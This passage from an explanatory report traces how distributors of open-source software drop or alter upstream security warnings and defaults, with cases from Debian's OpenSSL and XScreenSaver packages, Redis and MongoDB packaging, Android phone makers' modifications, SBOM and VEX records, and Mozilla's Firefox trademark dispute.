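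But Roeckx did ask, and in a reasonable place. Laurie said that openssl-dev was not for discussing OpenSSL's development, but the project's website said it was. *Debian, OpenSSL, and a lack of cooperation* (Edge, 2008) points out that the address Laurie recommended instead did not appear on the website or in the documentation. Distributors can't preserve a caveat that upstream never wrote, and one sentence beside the first line might have been enough here.

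### "DO NOT REMOVE", on both lines

OpenSSL's developers later added a comment in capitals warning against removing a line of code, as shown in *md rand*, a copy of the source file. Below the line, they explain that any fault lies with the program that supplies the data, and that removing the line leads to "really bad randomness" and very insecure keys.

OpenSSL's developers put a similar warning on the harmless second line. In June 2010 a programmer who had read it asked whether the PURIFY option, which leaves that line out, was safe (Maniscalco, *PURIFY flag in md_rand.c and a strongly worded comment*, 2010). Richard Levitte of OpenSSL replied that he had added both comments in reaction to the Debian flaw, without analysing the code much. His colleague Stephen Henson thought the second comment was a mistake. Levitte said they could probably remove the second line safely, but that he didn't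 dare.

Henson promised to clarify the code comment. Debian had kept the second line disabled when it repaired the flaw in 2008, according to a reader's comment on Edge's article about the lack of cooperation. A patch from Debian (2010), dated that December, still disables the line, and a new explanation in the surrounding code describes it as a small source of randomness that may trigger Valgrind warnings. An accurate description is more useful to packagers than a prohibition, which Debian's packagers would have had to ignore to keep a safe change.

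### Weak keys after the fix

Debian published its advisory on 13 May 2008, five or six days after the fix appeared in a public code repository. Anyone watching the repository could have learned of the flaw before Debian warned its users.

Installing the update fixed the generator but not the keys it had already made. Users had to find and replace those keys themselves, including any they had copied to computers that never ran Debian. Weimer also told users to treat any DSA key they had used on an affected system as compromised, even if they had generated it elsewhere, because each DSA signature needs a fresh random number.

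Many people were slow to replace their weak keys. Yilek and colleagues checked more than 50,000 web servers every day and found weak keys on 751 of them. Of the servers that were vulnerable four days after the announcement, 30% were still vulnerable almost six months later. Some certificate authorities, the companies that vouch for websites' identities, kept issuing certificates for weak keys long after the announcement.

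*16 years of CVE-2008-0166* (Böck, 2024) examined the keys that mail systems use to prove an email comes from the domain it names. Of 355,055 records, 855 still contained weak Debian keys, which allowed anyone to forge that proof. The affected domains included ones belonging to Cisco and Oracle. The count overstates how widespread the problem was, because 777 of the 855 records contained the same key, and most of those traced back to one email company.

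### XScreenSaver's notice about old versions

Debian's previous stable release never had the OpenSSL flaw, so in this case users who had not upgraded were safer. Age is an unreliable guide to whether software is safe, which was the main problem with a notice shown to Debian users in 2016.

XScreenSaver is a program that shows animations on an idle screen and can lock it. Its author, Jamie Zawinski, built in a check of the program's age. In *xscreensaver (5.30-1+deb8u1)*, a message to a Debian mailing list, Norbert (2016) reports that from 1 April 2016 he saw the warning "This version of xscreensaver is VERY OLD! Please upgrade!" He found in the source code that the warning appears once a version is more than 18 months old. His was from September 2014. He asked whether there would be a newer version for his release of Debian, which he could not provide himself.

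Users of Devuan, a distribution derived from Debian, got the same warning. In *xscreensaver issues* (2016), a discussion on Devuan's mailing list, Boruch Baum complained about two messages at every login, one saying the program was out of date and another saying the system's administrator was doing users a disservice by keeping it that way. Another participant called the warning a time bomb because its code had been in the package all along and began to act on a set date. The next day, someone in the thread posted a patch to remove "every trace" of it.

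#### Why Debian removed it

Debian's stable release keeps mostly the same versions of its programs throughout its life, so that an update doesn't suddenly change how a computer behaves. When someone finds a serious flaw, Debian's developers usually add the fix to the old version instead of switching to the new one. Norbert's copy was an example, because the "+deb8u1" at the end of its version number marks an update Debian had made for release 8. XScreenSaver's check looked only at the original date, so it missed such fixes.

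Debian also publishes a new stable release only about every two years, so the program in each release was bound to reach an 18-month limit. Most users would then see a warning they could obey only by installing the program from outside Debian, and Debian's updates would then no longer cover it.

Zawinski objected because people kept sending him reports of bugs he had already fixed. He asked Debian to stop shipping XScreenSaver altogether if it was going to ship old versions. In an earlier exchange, *Comment 1 for bug 1116006*, a user had said that Zawinski refused to read reports about a two-year-old version. Tormod Volden, who worked on the packages, replied that the version had been the newest one only seven months earlier, but admitted that later releases had fixed more than their change notes suggested.

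Zawinski's notice was therefore partly right, because the program was old and Debian's users lacked some ordinary bug fixes. But it was misleading if it made them think that nobody was maintaining their copy or that upgrading was up to them. XScreenSaver's licence let Debian edit the program freely, so Zawinski could only ask, whereas Mozilla had been able to use its trademark in a dispute with Debian over the Firefox name.

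Debian disabled the notice in version 5.34-2, which its change log describes as removing an "Easter egg" (a hidden joke). Ubuntu took the change from Debian in April 2016, so the log appears in an entry on Ubuntu's bug tracker, Launchpad's *xscreensaver complains "This version of xscreensaver is VERY OLD!"* (2016). Debian's own updates replaced the warning for serious flaws, but nothing replaced it for ordinary bugs. The packagers could have rewritten the notice to say that Debian maintains this version and that users should report bugs to Debian, which would also have met Zawinski's main complaint.

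#### The notice returns

The notice later came back in Ubuntu 22.10 and 23.04, according to the Launchpad report *xscreensaver Warning message "This version of xscreensaver is VERY OLD! Please upgrade!"*. The packager agreed that it was probably helpful for some users but called it alarming, and Ubuntu removed it again.

By 2024 the disagreement was eight years old and no closer to a solution, and Debian's packagers were checking in advance when the upgrade warning would appear. Debian's *stable changelog* (2024) includes a patch by Volden, dated 21 April, to stop a warning due to appear on 4 May. Users of that release who installed the update before then never saw the warning.

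### Redis without protected mode

XScreenSaver's notice exaggerated the danger to Debian's users. Users of Redis, a widely used database program, face the opposite risk. If they read the original project's documentation, they may think they have a protection that the repackaged version lacks.

The Redis developers warn on the project's security page that an outsider who can reach the database could delete everything in it with a single command. Many users still left their databases open to the internet, so the developers added *protected mode* in version 3.2.0. If someone starts Redis with the default settings and no password, it accepts commands only from programs on the same computer. This is a good default because it protects people who have never read the security page.

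Many developers run Redis from a container image. The official image for Docker, the best-known container software, comes with protected mode turned off. Each container has its own network address, so a web application in one container and Redis in another count as two different computers. With protected mode on, Redis would refuse the application's connections.

docker-library, the project that maintains Docker's official images, states this openly on the image's page. It explains that protected mode is off to make access from other containers easier. It warns that if users make Redis's port reachable from outside their computer, the database will be "open without a password to anyone", and strongly recommends setting a password first. The warning was still there in April 2026.

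A developer who keeps the port private loses little, because only the other containers on that network can connect. But one short option in the start command opens the port, and people often add it to look at their data from another machine. Their only protection is then a paragraph on a web page that they don't have to visit to download and start the image. OpenClaw's original installer at least made people answer a question first.

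OpenClaw's developers solved the same networking problem more safely by still requiring a credential inside a container. docker-library could similarly make its Redis image refuse to start without a password unless the user explicitly opts out. This would break many existing setups that start Redis without a password on a private network, but the image's maintainers could limit the disruption by applying the rule only to new major versions.

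#### Which of upstream's statements still hold

Only some of the statements in Redis's own documentation are true of the official image.

| Statement in Redis's documentation | In the official image |
|---|---|
| An outsider who gets in can delete all the data | True |
| With default settings and no password, Redis refuses outside connections | False, because protected mode is off |
| A line in the configuration file can limit Redis to local connections | True if the user supplies such a file, but "local" then means inside the container, so other containers can't connect |

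The first statement is about what Redis can do, which packaging rarely changes. The other two depend on settings and on where the program runs, which the distributor chooses. XScreenSaver's notice also contained both kinds of statement. Debian couldn't change the program's age, but the advice to upgrade was written as if users got the program directly from its author.

A distributor has good reason to change a statement that its own work has made false, but that doesn't justify removing one that is still true. False reassurances are more urgent to correct than unnecessary warnings. An unnecessary warning about an old screensaver annoys people and may teach them to ignore the next warning, but a developer who wrongly believes that protected mode is on could lose a whole database.

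Advice on how to fix a problem can become outdated in the same way. *i received an warning email from do stating my redis instance isnt* describes an email from the hosting company DigitalOcean, warning a user that outsiders could reach their Redis database. The warning was correct and useful. The instructions were to edit a file and restart Redis with a system command, but the user was running Redis in a container, not directly on the server, and had to ask others what to do.

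### MongoDB's safer packages

Packaging can also make a default safer. From version 2.6 to 3.4, the official packages of MongoDB, another widely used database program, for Debian, Red Hat and related Linux systems included a configuration file that made the database accept connections only from the computer it ran on. People who downloaded the plain program and started it without that file got a database that accepted connections from any network the computer was on and, by default, didn't ask for a password.

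In this case the same company was both upstream and packager, so it didn't have to persuade anyone else to accept the change. But the protection was only in the packages' configuration file, not in the program. A distributor that built its own product from the plain download, or wrote a new configuration file, would get the open default without choosing it, much as a company that skips OpenClaw's onboarding gets the shared conversation. In version 3.6, MongoDB's developers made local connections the default in the program itself, so a distributor then had to change the setting deliberately to open the database to the network.

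## Android phone makers and Google's compatibility rules

Android is open source as well, but hardly anyone gets it directly from Google. People buy phones on which several companies have changed the code, and most buyers cannot find out what changed. Android's licence allows these changes, just as XScreenSaver's licence let Debian edit the screensaver. But Google owns the Play Store and other apps that nearly every phone maker wants, and it supplies them only to makers that pass its tests.

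### From Google's code to a finished phone

Google publishes the basic system as the Android Open Source Project (AOSP). In 2021, Possemato, Aonzo and colleagues, in *Trust, But Verify*, described how makers turn it into a *system image*, the complete software of a new phone. Several companies usually contribute:

1. The phone maker copies one version of AOSP. Google released 47 versions of Android 9 alone, some with fixes that others lacked, so two "Android 9" phones could differ before their makers had changed anything.
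2. The chip supplier provides drivers, the programs that operate parts such as the camera, because Google can't write them for every device.
3. The maker adds apps and background services, and changes the security rules so that its additions work.
4. Mobile carriers and other partners, such as social networks, may add their own apps and settings.
5. If the maker wants to use the Android name and include Google's apps, it runs Google's tests and applies for certification.

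Android's best-known safety protections are *permissions*. An app needs the user's approval to read text messages, for example. Other protections are rules that users never see, such as a ban on ordinary apps writing to certain system files. Both kinds are part of the code, so a phone maker that copies Android keeps them unless it loosens them or adds a feature that bypasses them.

### Flaws in preinstalled apps

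*The impact of vendor customizations on Android security* (Wu, Grace and colleagues, 2013) examined ten phones, an older and a newer model each from Samsung, HTC, LG, Sony and Google. On average, 60% of the phones' security flaws came from makers' changes, according to NC State's summary, *Many Android Vulnerabilities Can Be Traced to Manufacturer Modifications* (2013). Some flaws made it possible to record sound or make calls without the user's permission, or to erase the user's data. The newer phones averaged 18.4 flaws and the older ones 22.4, but some newer models were less secure than their predecessors.

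Makers' changes accounted for an average of 60% of the flaws but also 80% of the preinstalled apps. On these averages, an app added by a maker had fewer flaws than one from AOSP, and makers weakened their phones mainly by adding so many. Sony, however, had added hundreds of apps, and its phones still seemed as safe as Google's own, according to Tom's Guide's *Most Android Security Flaws Come from Phone-Maker Apps*.

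Changed settings can cause flaws too. In *Harvesting Inconsistent Security Configurations in Custom Android ROMs via Differential Analysis*, Aafer, Zhang and Du (2016) compared 591 system images to find security settings that differed between them. If a function needs a strict permission on one phone and a weak one on another, one of the settings may be a mistake. Such differences were common, and the researchers confirmed on real phones that some allowed attacks. *AceDroid* (2018) also compared routes to the same data within a single phone, and found more inconsistencies in customised versions of Android.

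#### Who puts software on phones

In *An Analysis of Pre-installed Android Software*, Gamba, Rashed and colleagues (2019) asked volunteers to install an app that uploaded copies of their phones' pre-installed software. They collected 82,501 apps from 2,748 people, with phones of 1,742 models and 214 brands. Only 9% of the app files were in Google Play, so researchers who study apps from the store would have missed most of them.

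Many of the apps came from companies other than the phone's maker, including advertising firms. The researchers also found 4,845 permissions that makers, carriers and others had created. Such permissions can let one app get protected data through another, which undermines Android's own permissions.

Some makers had been careless, and phones from 21 brands contained apps signed with the "debug" certificates that programmers use for testing. Google Play does not accept such apps, because another app signed with the same certificate can use their functions without asking for permission.

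People who install a research app aren't typical phone owners, so the study is better evidence of what phone makers ship than of how many buyers are affected.

#### Current phones

The problem persists in recent phones. *Beyond Sensitive APIs* (Deng, Hao and colleagues, 2026) examined five system images from each of ten makers, including Google, Samsung and Xiaomi. The researchers studied the interface through which Android apps share data with each other, and looked for routes that would let an ordinary app read or change something protected. Their analysis tool reported 819. They tested a random 492 and confirmed that 468 worked. Makers have so far confirmed 278 of the reports.

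The 819 routes run through only 424 components, so there may be fewer separate mistakes than routes. Software from outside AOSP contained about 92% of the routes and made up 84% of the apps examined, so it had a little over twice as many weak routes per app as AOSP's own software. The 2013 figures showed the opposite, but Wu and colleagues counted many kinds of flaw, while Deng and colleagues counted only one.

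Twenty of the routes led to actions that AI assistants can perform or to personal information they use. These routes become more dangerous as makers add more capable agents, such as Xiaomi's miclaw.

Phone makers have sometimes responded to Google's restrictions on data by adding other ways for apps to read it. Early versions of Android let any app read permanent identifiers such as the phone's serial number, which advertisers can use to recognise a phone even after its owner has reset it. Google restricted access, and some companies that customise Android then copied the identifiers into other system settings. In 2025, *On the (In)Security of Non-resettable Device Identifiers in Custom Android Systems* reported 11,812 such copies in 1,814 system images, and 4,813 of the copies lacked adequate protection. Google's restriction remained in those phones' code, but an app could get around it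 by reading a copy.

### How any app could read text messages on OnePlus phones

On Android, an app needs the user's permission to read text messages. Rapid7's *CVE-2025-10184* (2025) describes how the phone maker OnePlus undermined this protection on several of its phones, and probably many more.

Android keeps messages in a database, and a permission controls access to it. OnePlus had added three more interfaces, absent from Google's Pixel 7a, to the same part of the system. They required the usual permission for reading but none for writing, so any app could send them changes. They also had a SQL injection flaw, like Anthropic's example SQLite server. An app could combine the two mistakes to work out what the stored messages said.

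An app with no permissions could therefore read someone's texts without their knowledge, including the login codes that many services send by text message.

The permission request still appeared whenever an app asked for access in the normal way, so it gave false reassurance, much like Redis's description of protected mode. A careful user who had refused an app access to their messages had good reason to believe that the app couldn't read them.

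The tested copies of version 11 of OnePlus's system didn't have the flaw. Rapid7 concluded that the flaw arrived with version 12 in 2021, which means it lasted about four years.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 May | Rapid7 first emails OnePlus's security team and gets no reply |
| 3 July | OnePlus's customer support promises to pass the request on, but nobody follows up |
| 16 August | Rapid7 asks OnePlus's business partner Oppo for an introduction and gets no reply |
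| 23 September | Rapid7 publishes the flaw |
| 24 September | OnePlus replies that it is investigating |
| 11 October | OnePlus tells Rapid7 that updates for two models have begun to roll out |

OnePlus had a programme for reporting flaws, but Rapid7 refused to use it because of its confidentiality terms. Oppo later fixed the same flaw in one of its own phones.

Deng and colleagues found a similar gap in a messaging app on hundreds of millions of phones. Other apps needed permission to read its messages but not to change them, and the only other check relied on the requesting app's own claim to be a trusted program. An ordinary app could therefore rewrite a message the user had already received, such as one from their bank.

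### "Never allow" rules that makers removed

Possemato and colleagues checked 2,907 system images from 42 makers, published between 2010 and 2020, against Google's requirements. About 20% (579) broke at least one mandatory security rule, including 11 that Google had published.

The most common breach involved SELinux, a part of Android that limits what each program can do even if an attacker takes it over. Makers have to write SELinux rules for the programs they add. Google includes "never allow" rules to prevent dangerous mistakes. If a maker's rule conflicts with one of these, the software that assembles the rules stops with an error. Since Android 5.0, Google has forbidden makers to change or remove the "never allow" rules.

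A maker can still remove the error by deleting the "never allow" rule that caused it. To find out which makers had done this, the researchers added each maker's rules to Google's original set and tried to assemble the result. If a "never allow" rule made this fail, the maker must have removed or weakened that rule.

| Android version | Images checked | Images that broke a "never allow" rule |
|---|---|---|
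| 5.0 and 5.1 | 309 | 21 (6.8%) |
| 6.0 | 359 | 58 (16.2%) |
| 7.0 and 7.1 | 389 | 11 (2.8%) |
| 8.0 and 8.1 | 280 | 231 (82.5%) |
| 9 | 196 | 122 (62.2%) |

Google had almost completely redesigned SELinux for Android 8, and makers had to fit their old additions to the new rules, which probably explains much of the jump. Possemato and colleagues think that most makers were simply fixing compatibility problems in a hurry, since deleting a rule is much easier than redesigning a feature. Debian's packager had similarly silenced Valgrind's warnings about OpenSSL, but he had asked OpenSSL's developers first.

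On some of its phones, Motorola changed a single rule, which cancelled Google's protection against a known flaw and allowed attackers to take full control of those phones.

The overall 20% figure probably understates the problem on the newer phones in the sample, because it includes images from before Google had any of these rules and others the researchers could only partly check. The figure is also a share of system images, not of phones in use, and it covers no versions after Android 9.

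#### Inherited programs and added ones

Programs that makers took from AOSP usually kept the standard protections against memory attacks. Programs that makers added had fewer of them, and around 40% lacked one of the oldest. But two newer protections, which Google strongly recommended keeping, were each missing from at least one inherited program in roughly half of the 196 Android 9 images.

Some makers also left testing tools in finished phones. In 18 images from two makers, a network monitoring program started when the phone booted, ran with full privileges and recorded part of every incoming packet. Some images contained an outdated version with publicly known flaws.

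### What Google's controls can and can't detect

Google uses several methods to preserve Android's protections.

| Control | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Compatibility Definition Document, the written rules for each version | Which protections a maker has to keep | Risks that the rules don't mention |
| Automated tests | Breaches that a program can recognise | Other breaches, and makers that get around a test |
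| Certification | Whether a device has passed the tests | Whatever the tests miss, and every maker that doesn't apply |
| Patch-level date | Which of Google's fixes the maker says it has installed | False dates, and flaws in the maker's own code |
| Public disclosure of makers' flaws | Flaws that someone has found and reported | Everything else |

The Compatibility Definition Document has had a security chapter since its first edition in 2009. It marks each rule as mandatory or recommended, and Google often makes a strong recommendation mandatory in the next version. This gives makers some warning, but new protections can remain optional for a while.

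The automated tests cover only some of the written rules, and makers run them on their own devices. Possemato and colleagues found 162 images whose kernel, the core of the operating system, lacked settings that the tests for Android 8 and later require. Those images should have failed the tests, but all contained Google's apps, so Google had presumably certified them. It is unclear whether the makers reported false results, the tests were faulty or Google granted exceptions.

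Tests are also poor at catching flaws in features that only one maker has. A OnePlus phone would pass a test that checks whether Android's normal message interface requires permission, because the flaw was in other interfaces that Google's test writers had no reason to know about.

The rules have force because a phone needs certification to include the Play Store, and few people would buy a phone without the store in countries where they rely on it. This gives Google much more leverage than Zawinski had in the dispute over XScreenSaver. The high rate of breaches among certified phones suggests that Google either didn't notice them or chose not to act.

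Google started the Android Partner Vulnerability Initiative in 2020 to publish flaws it finds in phone makers' own code. Outside researchers can also publish flaws, as Rapid7 did after OnePlus ignored private messages for almost five months. OnePlus replied within a day of publication. Publishing a flaw can also help attackers, who in this case could read about it before it was fixed.

### The patch date in a phone's settings

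Android's settings include a *patch level*, the date through which the maker claims to have installed all of Google's required fixes. In 2018, the company Security Research Labs checked phones' software for the patches their dates implied and found that some phones from several makers lacked some of them. Google replied that a maker might have removed a faulty feature instead of patching it, in which case the phone would be safe. That can explain some missing patches, but users can't tell which ones from the date.

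An accurate security patch date doesn't cover flaws in the phone maker's own additions to Android either. In the summer of 2025, a OnePlus phone could have had every fix from Google and still let any app read its owner's messages.

#### Why updates arrive late

Google tells Android phone makers about flaws at least a month before it publishes them, but fixes still often arrive late, as the Linux kernel fixes for Google's own Pixel phones did. Makers of OpenClaw-based products get no such notice.

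*A Device Centric Analysis of Android Security Updates* covers 599 devices from four makers and links some of the delay in updates to the makers' support policies. Some models get updates monthly, while others get them quarterly or twice a year. A larger study, *Unveiling the Global Landscape of Android Security Updates*, used 567,000 records from 2014 to 2024 and found large differences in updates between makers, types of device and regions. Two phones with the same patch date today may therefore have very different patch dates in three months.

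Google tried to speed up updates with Project Treble, which it introduced in Android 8. Treble puts makers' additions in a separate part of the system, so a maker can install Google's fixes without adapting its own code. But Possemato and colleagues found that makers kept changing Google's part as well. On average, makers had added functions to about a fifth of the system libraries that their phones shared with AOSP. These changes can slow updates down again.

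#### Fewer fixes in the monthly releases

In 2025, Google began saving most patches for larger quarterly releases and using the monthly ones for the flaws it considers most dangerous. This helps phone makers that could never keep up with a full set of patches every month, and it gives them more time to test each update.

The drawback is that less urgent fixes may wait longer. Makers know about the flaws in the meantime, so a leak from one maker could help attackers target phones from all the others. The patch date has also become harder to interpret, because a phone two months behind may lack almost no fixes or a whole quarter's, depending on which months it missed.

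### BADBOX 2.0 and uncertified devices

A maker that doesn't need Google's apps can ignore all these controls and use AOSP for free. In Gamba and colleagues' sample, only 22% of the brands were certified partners, but two of them, Samsung and Huawei, accounted for up to 45% of the devices.

Many cheap TV boxes and tablets run AOSP without certification. Criminals used such devices to build BADBOX 2.0, a network of infected machines that they controlled remotely. They used the network to load and click on advertisements that the devices' owners never saw, break into accounts, and spread malware. Some devices came with malware already installed, and others got it from apps that users had downloaded from unofficial stores, according to HUMAN Security's *The BADBOX 2.0 Operation*.

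HUMAN Security, one of the companies that uncovered the network, reported more than a million infected devices in 222 countries and territories. Google later put the number at over 10 million by April 2025, according to CyberSec24's *BADBOX Malware Returns on Cheap Android Streaming Devices* (2026). The increase may reflect later discoveries, since researchers often find more of such a network after they first describe it. HUMAN Security also reported a figure of about 3.5 million, but it counts internet addresses and includes two other malware families, so it doesn't help to decide between the first two.

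Researchers and companies disrupted BADBOX 2.0, but a successor, BADBOX 3.0, appeared. At its peak, it sent about 40 billion fake advertising requests a day (ThreatRoundup, 2026). It also let strangers send traffic through device owners' home internet connections, which can make the strangers' activity look like the household's own. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *A new malware network is generating 40 billion fake ad requests* that some of the devices were already infected when customers unpacked them.

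#### When the maker is the suspect

In November 2026, Google accused Videostrong Technology of putting a backdoor, a hidden means of remote access, in more than 1.3 million of its own TV boxes (*Shutting the Door on the XCPE Botnet*, 2026). Google states with high confidence that the company created the backdoor deliberately and sold access to criminals.

If that is right, no upstream warning or default could have protected the buyers, because a maker controls everything on the device, including the screens that would display a warning, and can turn off any protection. The remaining defences are outside the device. For example, retailers can refuse to sell it, and companies can cut off the servers it connects to.

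HUMAN Security advises people to buy only devices with Google's Play Protect certification. This is sensible for someone choosing between two TV boxes, because a certified box has at least passed some tests. But certification is weaker evidence that a device is safe, because many certified system images broke Google's rules. Phone buyers need to be careful too. Townsend (2026), in *Pre-Baked Firmware Malware Hits Budget Android Devices in 150+ Countries*, reports that the security company Bitdefender found malware preinstalled on budget smartphones.

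### Objections to Google's control

The contracts that help Google enforce security rules can also help it keep out competitors. In 2018, the European Commission fined Google €4.34 billion over its terms for Android. Makers that wanted Google's apps had to promise not to sell any device with an unapproved version of Android, so a maker that tried a rival version on one model risked losing the Play Store on all its others.

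Google argued that incompatible versions would harm users and app developers. This has some merit, since an app that relies on a permission needs it to work the same way on every phone. But the security argument supports the tests much better than the ban, because Google could require each certified device to pass the tests without restricting what else the maker sells.

Volunteers who make their own versions of Android also object to Google's Play Integrity service, which lets app developers check whether an app is running on a certified device with unmodified software. Banks can use it to refuse phones that an attacker may have altered, but it can also shut out people who replaced their phone's software to make it safer. TechIssuesToday's *The Android you loved for its freedom is slipping away* mentions a late 2024 petition against these limits, and gives the example of LineageOS, a community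 version that still supports Google's Pixel 2 long after official updates ended. The article is an opinion piece and does not measure any effect on security. Still, an old phone with recent fixes from volunteers may well be safer than the same phone with its last official software, even though only the official software passes the check.

Makers also add protections, and a rule against every change would prevent this. Samsung's Knox, for example, monitors the core of the system for tampering while the phone is running. Deng and colleagues extracted 10,950 access checks from preinstalled apps and found that 79% relied on evidence that an ordinary app can't easily fake, such as a digital signature or a matching permission. Most of the others relied on something an attacker could imitate, most often the name of the app making the request.

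## What an upstream project can do to keep its warnings attached

An open-source project can make its warnings harder to lose by publishing information that other companies' software reads automatically, setting conditions for using its name, building warnings into the program and telling distributors about flaws early. A determined distributor can get around all of these measures. Google can enforce its rules because phone makers want the Play Store, but most open-source projects have nothing comparable to withhold, and the MIT licence lets distributors delete any warning. Still, many of the losses described so far look more like carelessness than deliberate removal, and carelessness is easier to prevent.

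### Component lists, advisories and status statements

A *software bill of materials* (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components inside a product. *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), written by the US cyber-security agency CISA with 17 partner organisations, lists 17 pieces of information that an SBOM should contain. Nine describe the SBOM itself, including who made it and when. The other eight describe each component: its name, producer, version, licence, identifiers, links to other components, *hash* (a fingerprint calculated from the file), and the method used to calculate the hash.

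An SBOM doesn't show which components have flaws, so security tools combine it with other records. The Common Security Advisory Framework (CSAF) is a standard format for security advisories. A Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX) statement records whether a particular flaw affects a particular product. For example, if an image editor called PhotoPad contains libwebp, a library that displays WebP images, a VEX statement can record whether a flaw in libwebp affects PhotoPad.

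| Record | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| SBOM | The components of a product | PhotoPad 5 contains libwebp 1.3.1 |
| CSAF advisory | A flaw, its severity, the affected and fixed versions, and what users can do | Versions of libwebp before 1.3.2 have a critical flaw, so update |
| VEX statement | One of four statuses: affected, not affected, fixed or under investigation | PhotoPad 5 is affected |

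VEX statements save work because a product can contain a faulty component without ever using the faulty part.

These records would help identify old copies of OpenClaw. If the maker of 360's Claw1 had published an SBOM, its customers' security tools could have matched the old OpenClaw version against the canvas advisory without waiting for the maker. CISA also recommends that programmers who paste in someone else's code list it as a fork, which would apply to people who copied Anthropic's Postgres server by hand.

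A distributor can get around the system by publishing no SBOM or by withholding entries. CISA asks authors to state when they are withholding something. Its guidance is not binding, though some laws do impose requirements. Hosted services are harder to cover because their software changes so often that a new list for every change could overwhelm both the maker and the customer.

CISA designed component lists for software to read, so they can be useful even though most people won't read one with several hundred entries. They are less useful to someone who installed QClaw at home, because that person has no tool to read them.

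### The libwebp flaw that looked like a Chrome flaw

Automatic matching works only if the record of a flaw names the right component. On 11 September 2023, Google announced a Chrome update that fixed a critical flaw attackers were already using. Its entry in the CVE catalogue, CVE-2023-4863, described it as a flaw in Google Chrome. Three days later, Caudill (2023), in *Whose CVE Is It Anyway?*, pointed out that the repaired code was in libwebp, which many other programs use. CERT-EU's *Security Advisory 2023-063* (2023) lists GIMP, LibreOffice and Telegram among them, as well as apps built with Google's Flutter toolkit.

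PhotoPad's maker could have had a perfect SBOM and still received no alert. A tool searching for flaws in libwebp 1.3.1 would have found nothing, because the vulnerability entry gave only a Chrome version number.

Solar Designer (2023), in *CVE-2023-4863*, reported the flaw to a public mailing list for open-source security on 21 September and said someone should have done so about ten days earlier. Google then gave the flaw a second number, according to The Record's *Vulnerability in popular ‘libwebp’ code more widespread than expected*. This left two catalogue entries for one flaw, and Salvatore (2023), a member of the same list, asked the organisations responsible to clarify whether one should be removed. OSV's current record, *CVE-2023-4863* (2023), names both Chrome and libwebp and lists the second number as an alias.

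CyberInsider's *Zero day vulnerability in ubiquitous lib puts millions at risk* blames the confusion for late responses from many software makers. Some might have been late anyway, since makers of phones and code editors are often slow to respond. But the wrong label was avoidable, especially since Google helps maintain libwebp.

The same thing could happen with OpenClaw. If someone found a flaw in QClaw that came from OpenClaw's code, but recorded it only under QClaw's name, the makers of Kimi Claw and MaxClaw might not realise that their products had it too.

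### Why "not for beginners" doesn't fit

Security flaws suit these formats because each one has a number, affects certain versions and is fixed by an update. If a flaw affects versions before 1.3.2, a program can determine that 1.3.1 is affected. OpenClaw's early advice that people without basic security knowledge shouldn't run it doesn't suit these formats. It covered every version, no update could fix the problem, and whether it applied depended on the user's knowledge, which isn't in any database.

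"Assumes one trusted user" is a little easier to check, because a program can count how many people send messages to an agent. However, whether the assumption holds depends on how each customer uses the product, while an SBOM describes the product's files. None of CISA's 17 fields has room for such a statement. An SBOM may include configuration files, but that is optional, and listing a file doesn't show that one of its settings turns off the sandbox.

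A project could publish the warning as a security advisory that covers all versions and lists no fix. Security tools would then flag every copy of the program permanently, and administrators would soon mute the alert, perhaps along with more urgent ones.

### Bills of materials for AI

In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published voluntary guidelines on what an SBOM for an AI product should contain. An SBOM that follows them would come closer to carrying warnings, at least for models, because it should list each model's known weaknesses and limitations, its intended uses, and any earlier model it came from. An SBOM for the children's clinic app in the earlier example would record that the model's developers had trained it on notes about adults. An SBOM for a product that used `deepseek-r1:8b` would show that the model was based on Llama.

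Under the guidelines, authors should also show when one piece of software is largely derived from another. Readers could then trace a renamed fork back to OpenClaw and its advisories.

For the product as a whole, the guidelines are less useful. One field is for the "intended application area", but its examples, such as healthcare and finance, describe what a product does, not who should avoid it. Another field lists the security controls in place, such as filters against prompt injection, but no field lists protections that upstream recommends and the distributor has left out. The distributor of a hosted agent with a firewall but no approval prompts could list the firewall without disclosing that the prompts are missing.

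The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group also considered a field for how much an AI system can decide by itself, which would help people judge how much damage a compromised agent could do. It left the field out, partly because countries may deal with autonomy differently, for instance through safety rules. This might have been the most useful field for OpenClaw.

ANSSI, the French cyber-security agency, expects the guidelines to change as AI develops (*Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence*, 2026). The Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026) mentions work on open-source tools within OWASP, a non-profit group for software security. A tool can check that the field for limitations contains some text, but not whether the text is accurate. Many model cards contain automatically generated text, so some distributors will probably fill the field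 with something equally uninformative.

### What Mozilla could demand for the Firefox name

An open-source licence gives people rights to the code but usually not to the project's name. If the name is a trademark, its owner can set conditions for using it. Mozilla lets anyone pass on unaltered copies of Firefox free of charge, but they must supply the latest version and may not change the default settings or the installation process. Anyone who distributes a modified version under the Firefox name needs written permission. A similar rule for OpenClaw would cover its default settings, its onboarding and delays in passing on patches.

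Debian's dispute with Mozilla shows the drawbacks of restricting what distributors can change. *The end of the Iceweasel Age* (Willis, 2016) traces the dispute to 2004, when Mozilla's strictest rules barred distributors from changing Firefox's search engines, extensions or folder structure and required approval for other changes. Debian had to make some changes because its users get updates through Debian's own package system rather than Firefox's updater. It also added security fixes to old versions of Firefox, as it does for other programs in its stable releases. Mozilla objected even to those fixes, so its conditions could have made Debian's users less safe.

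Debian could not accept special permission from Mozilla, because its free-software guidelines rule out rights that apply only to Debian and not to the people who copy from it. In February 2006 Mike Connor of Mozilla filed a bug report about Debian's use of the name Firefox. Debian responded by renaming the browser Iceweasel and kept shipping nearly the same program.

The two sides disagreed about how much Debian had changed Firefox. In *Facts about Debian and Mozilla® Firefox®*, glandium, who helped maintain the Debian package, wrote that critics had complained of patches 100,000 lines long, but the real figure was 2,654, excluding Debian's packaging files and some automatically generated code. He said most of the changes either came from Mozilla's own code and bug reports or had been sent to Mozilla for review. But his list includes changes to "some other default preferences", so Mozilla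 had some reason to want a say.

In 2016 Mozilla accepted that Debian's patches didn't harm Firefox's quality. Wise worried that Mozilla was again giving permission to Debian alone (Wise, 2016, *Renaming Iceweasel to Firefox*). Connor replied that this wasn't an exception, because Mozilla had always tried to allow changes that don't harm users' security, privacy or expectations (Connor, 2016, *Renaming Iceweasel to Firefox*). Firefox returned to Debian's development version on 10 March (glandium, 2016, *RIP Iceweasel, 13 Nov 2006*).

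Mozilla had also begun to maintain some versions of Firefox for longer, which removed much of the need for Debian's own security patches. OpenClaw's developers could likewise maintain a version that receives only security fixes for a year, which would suit companies that can't adapt their products to every release.

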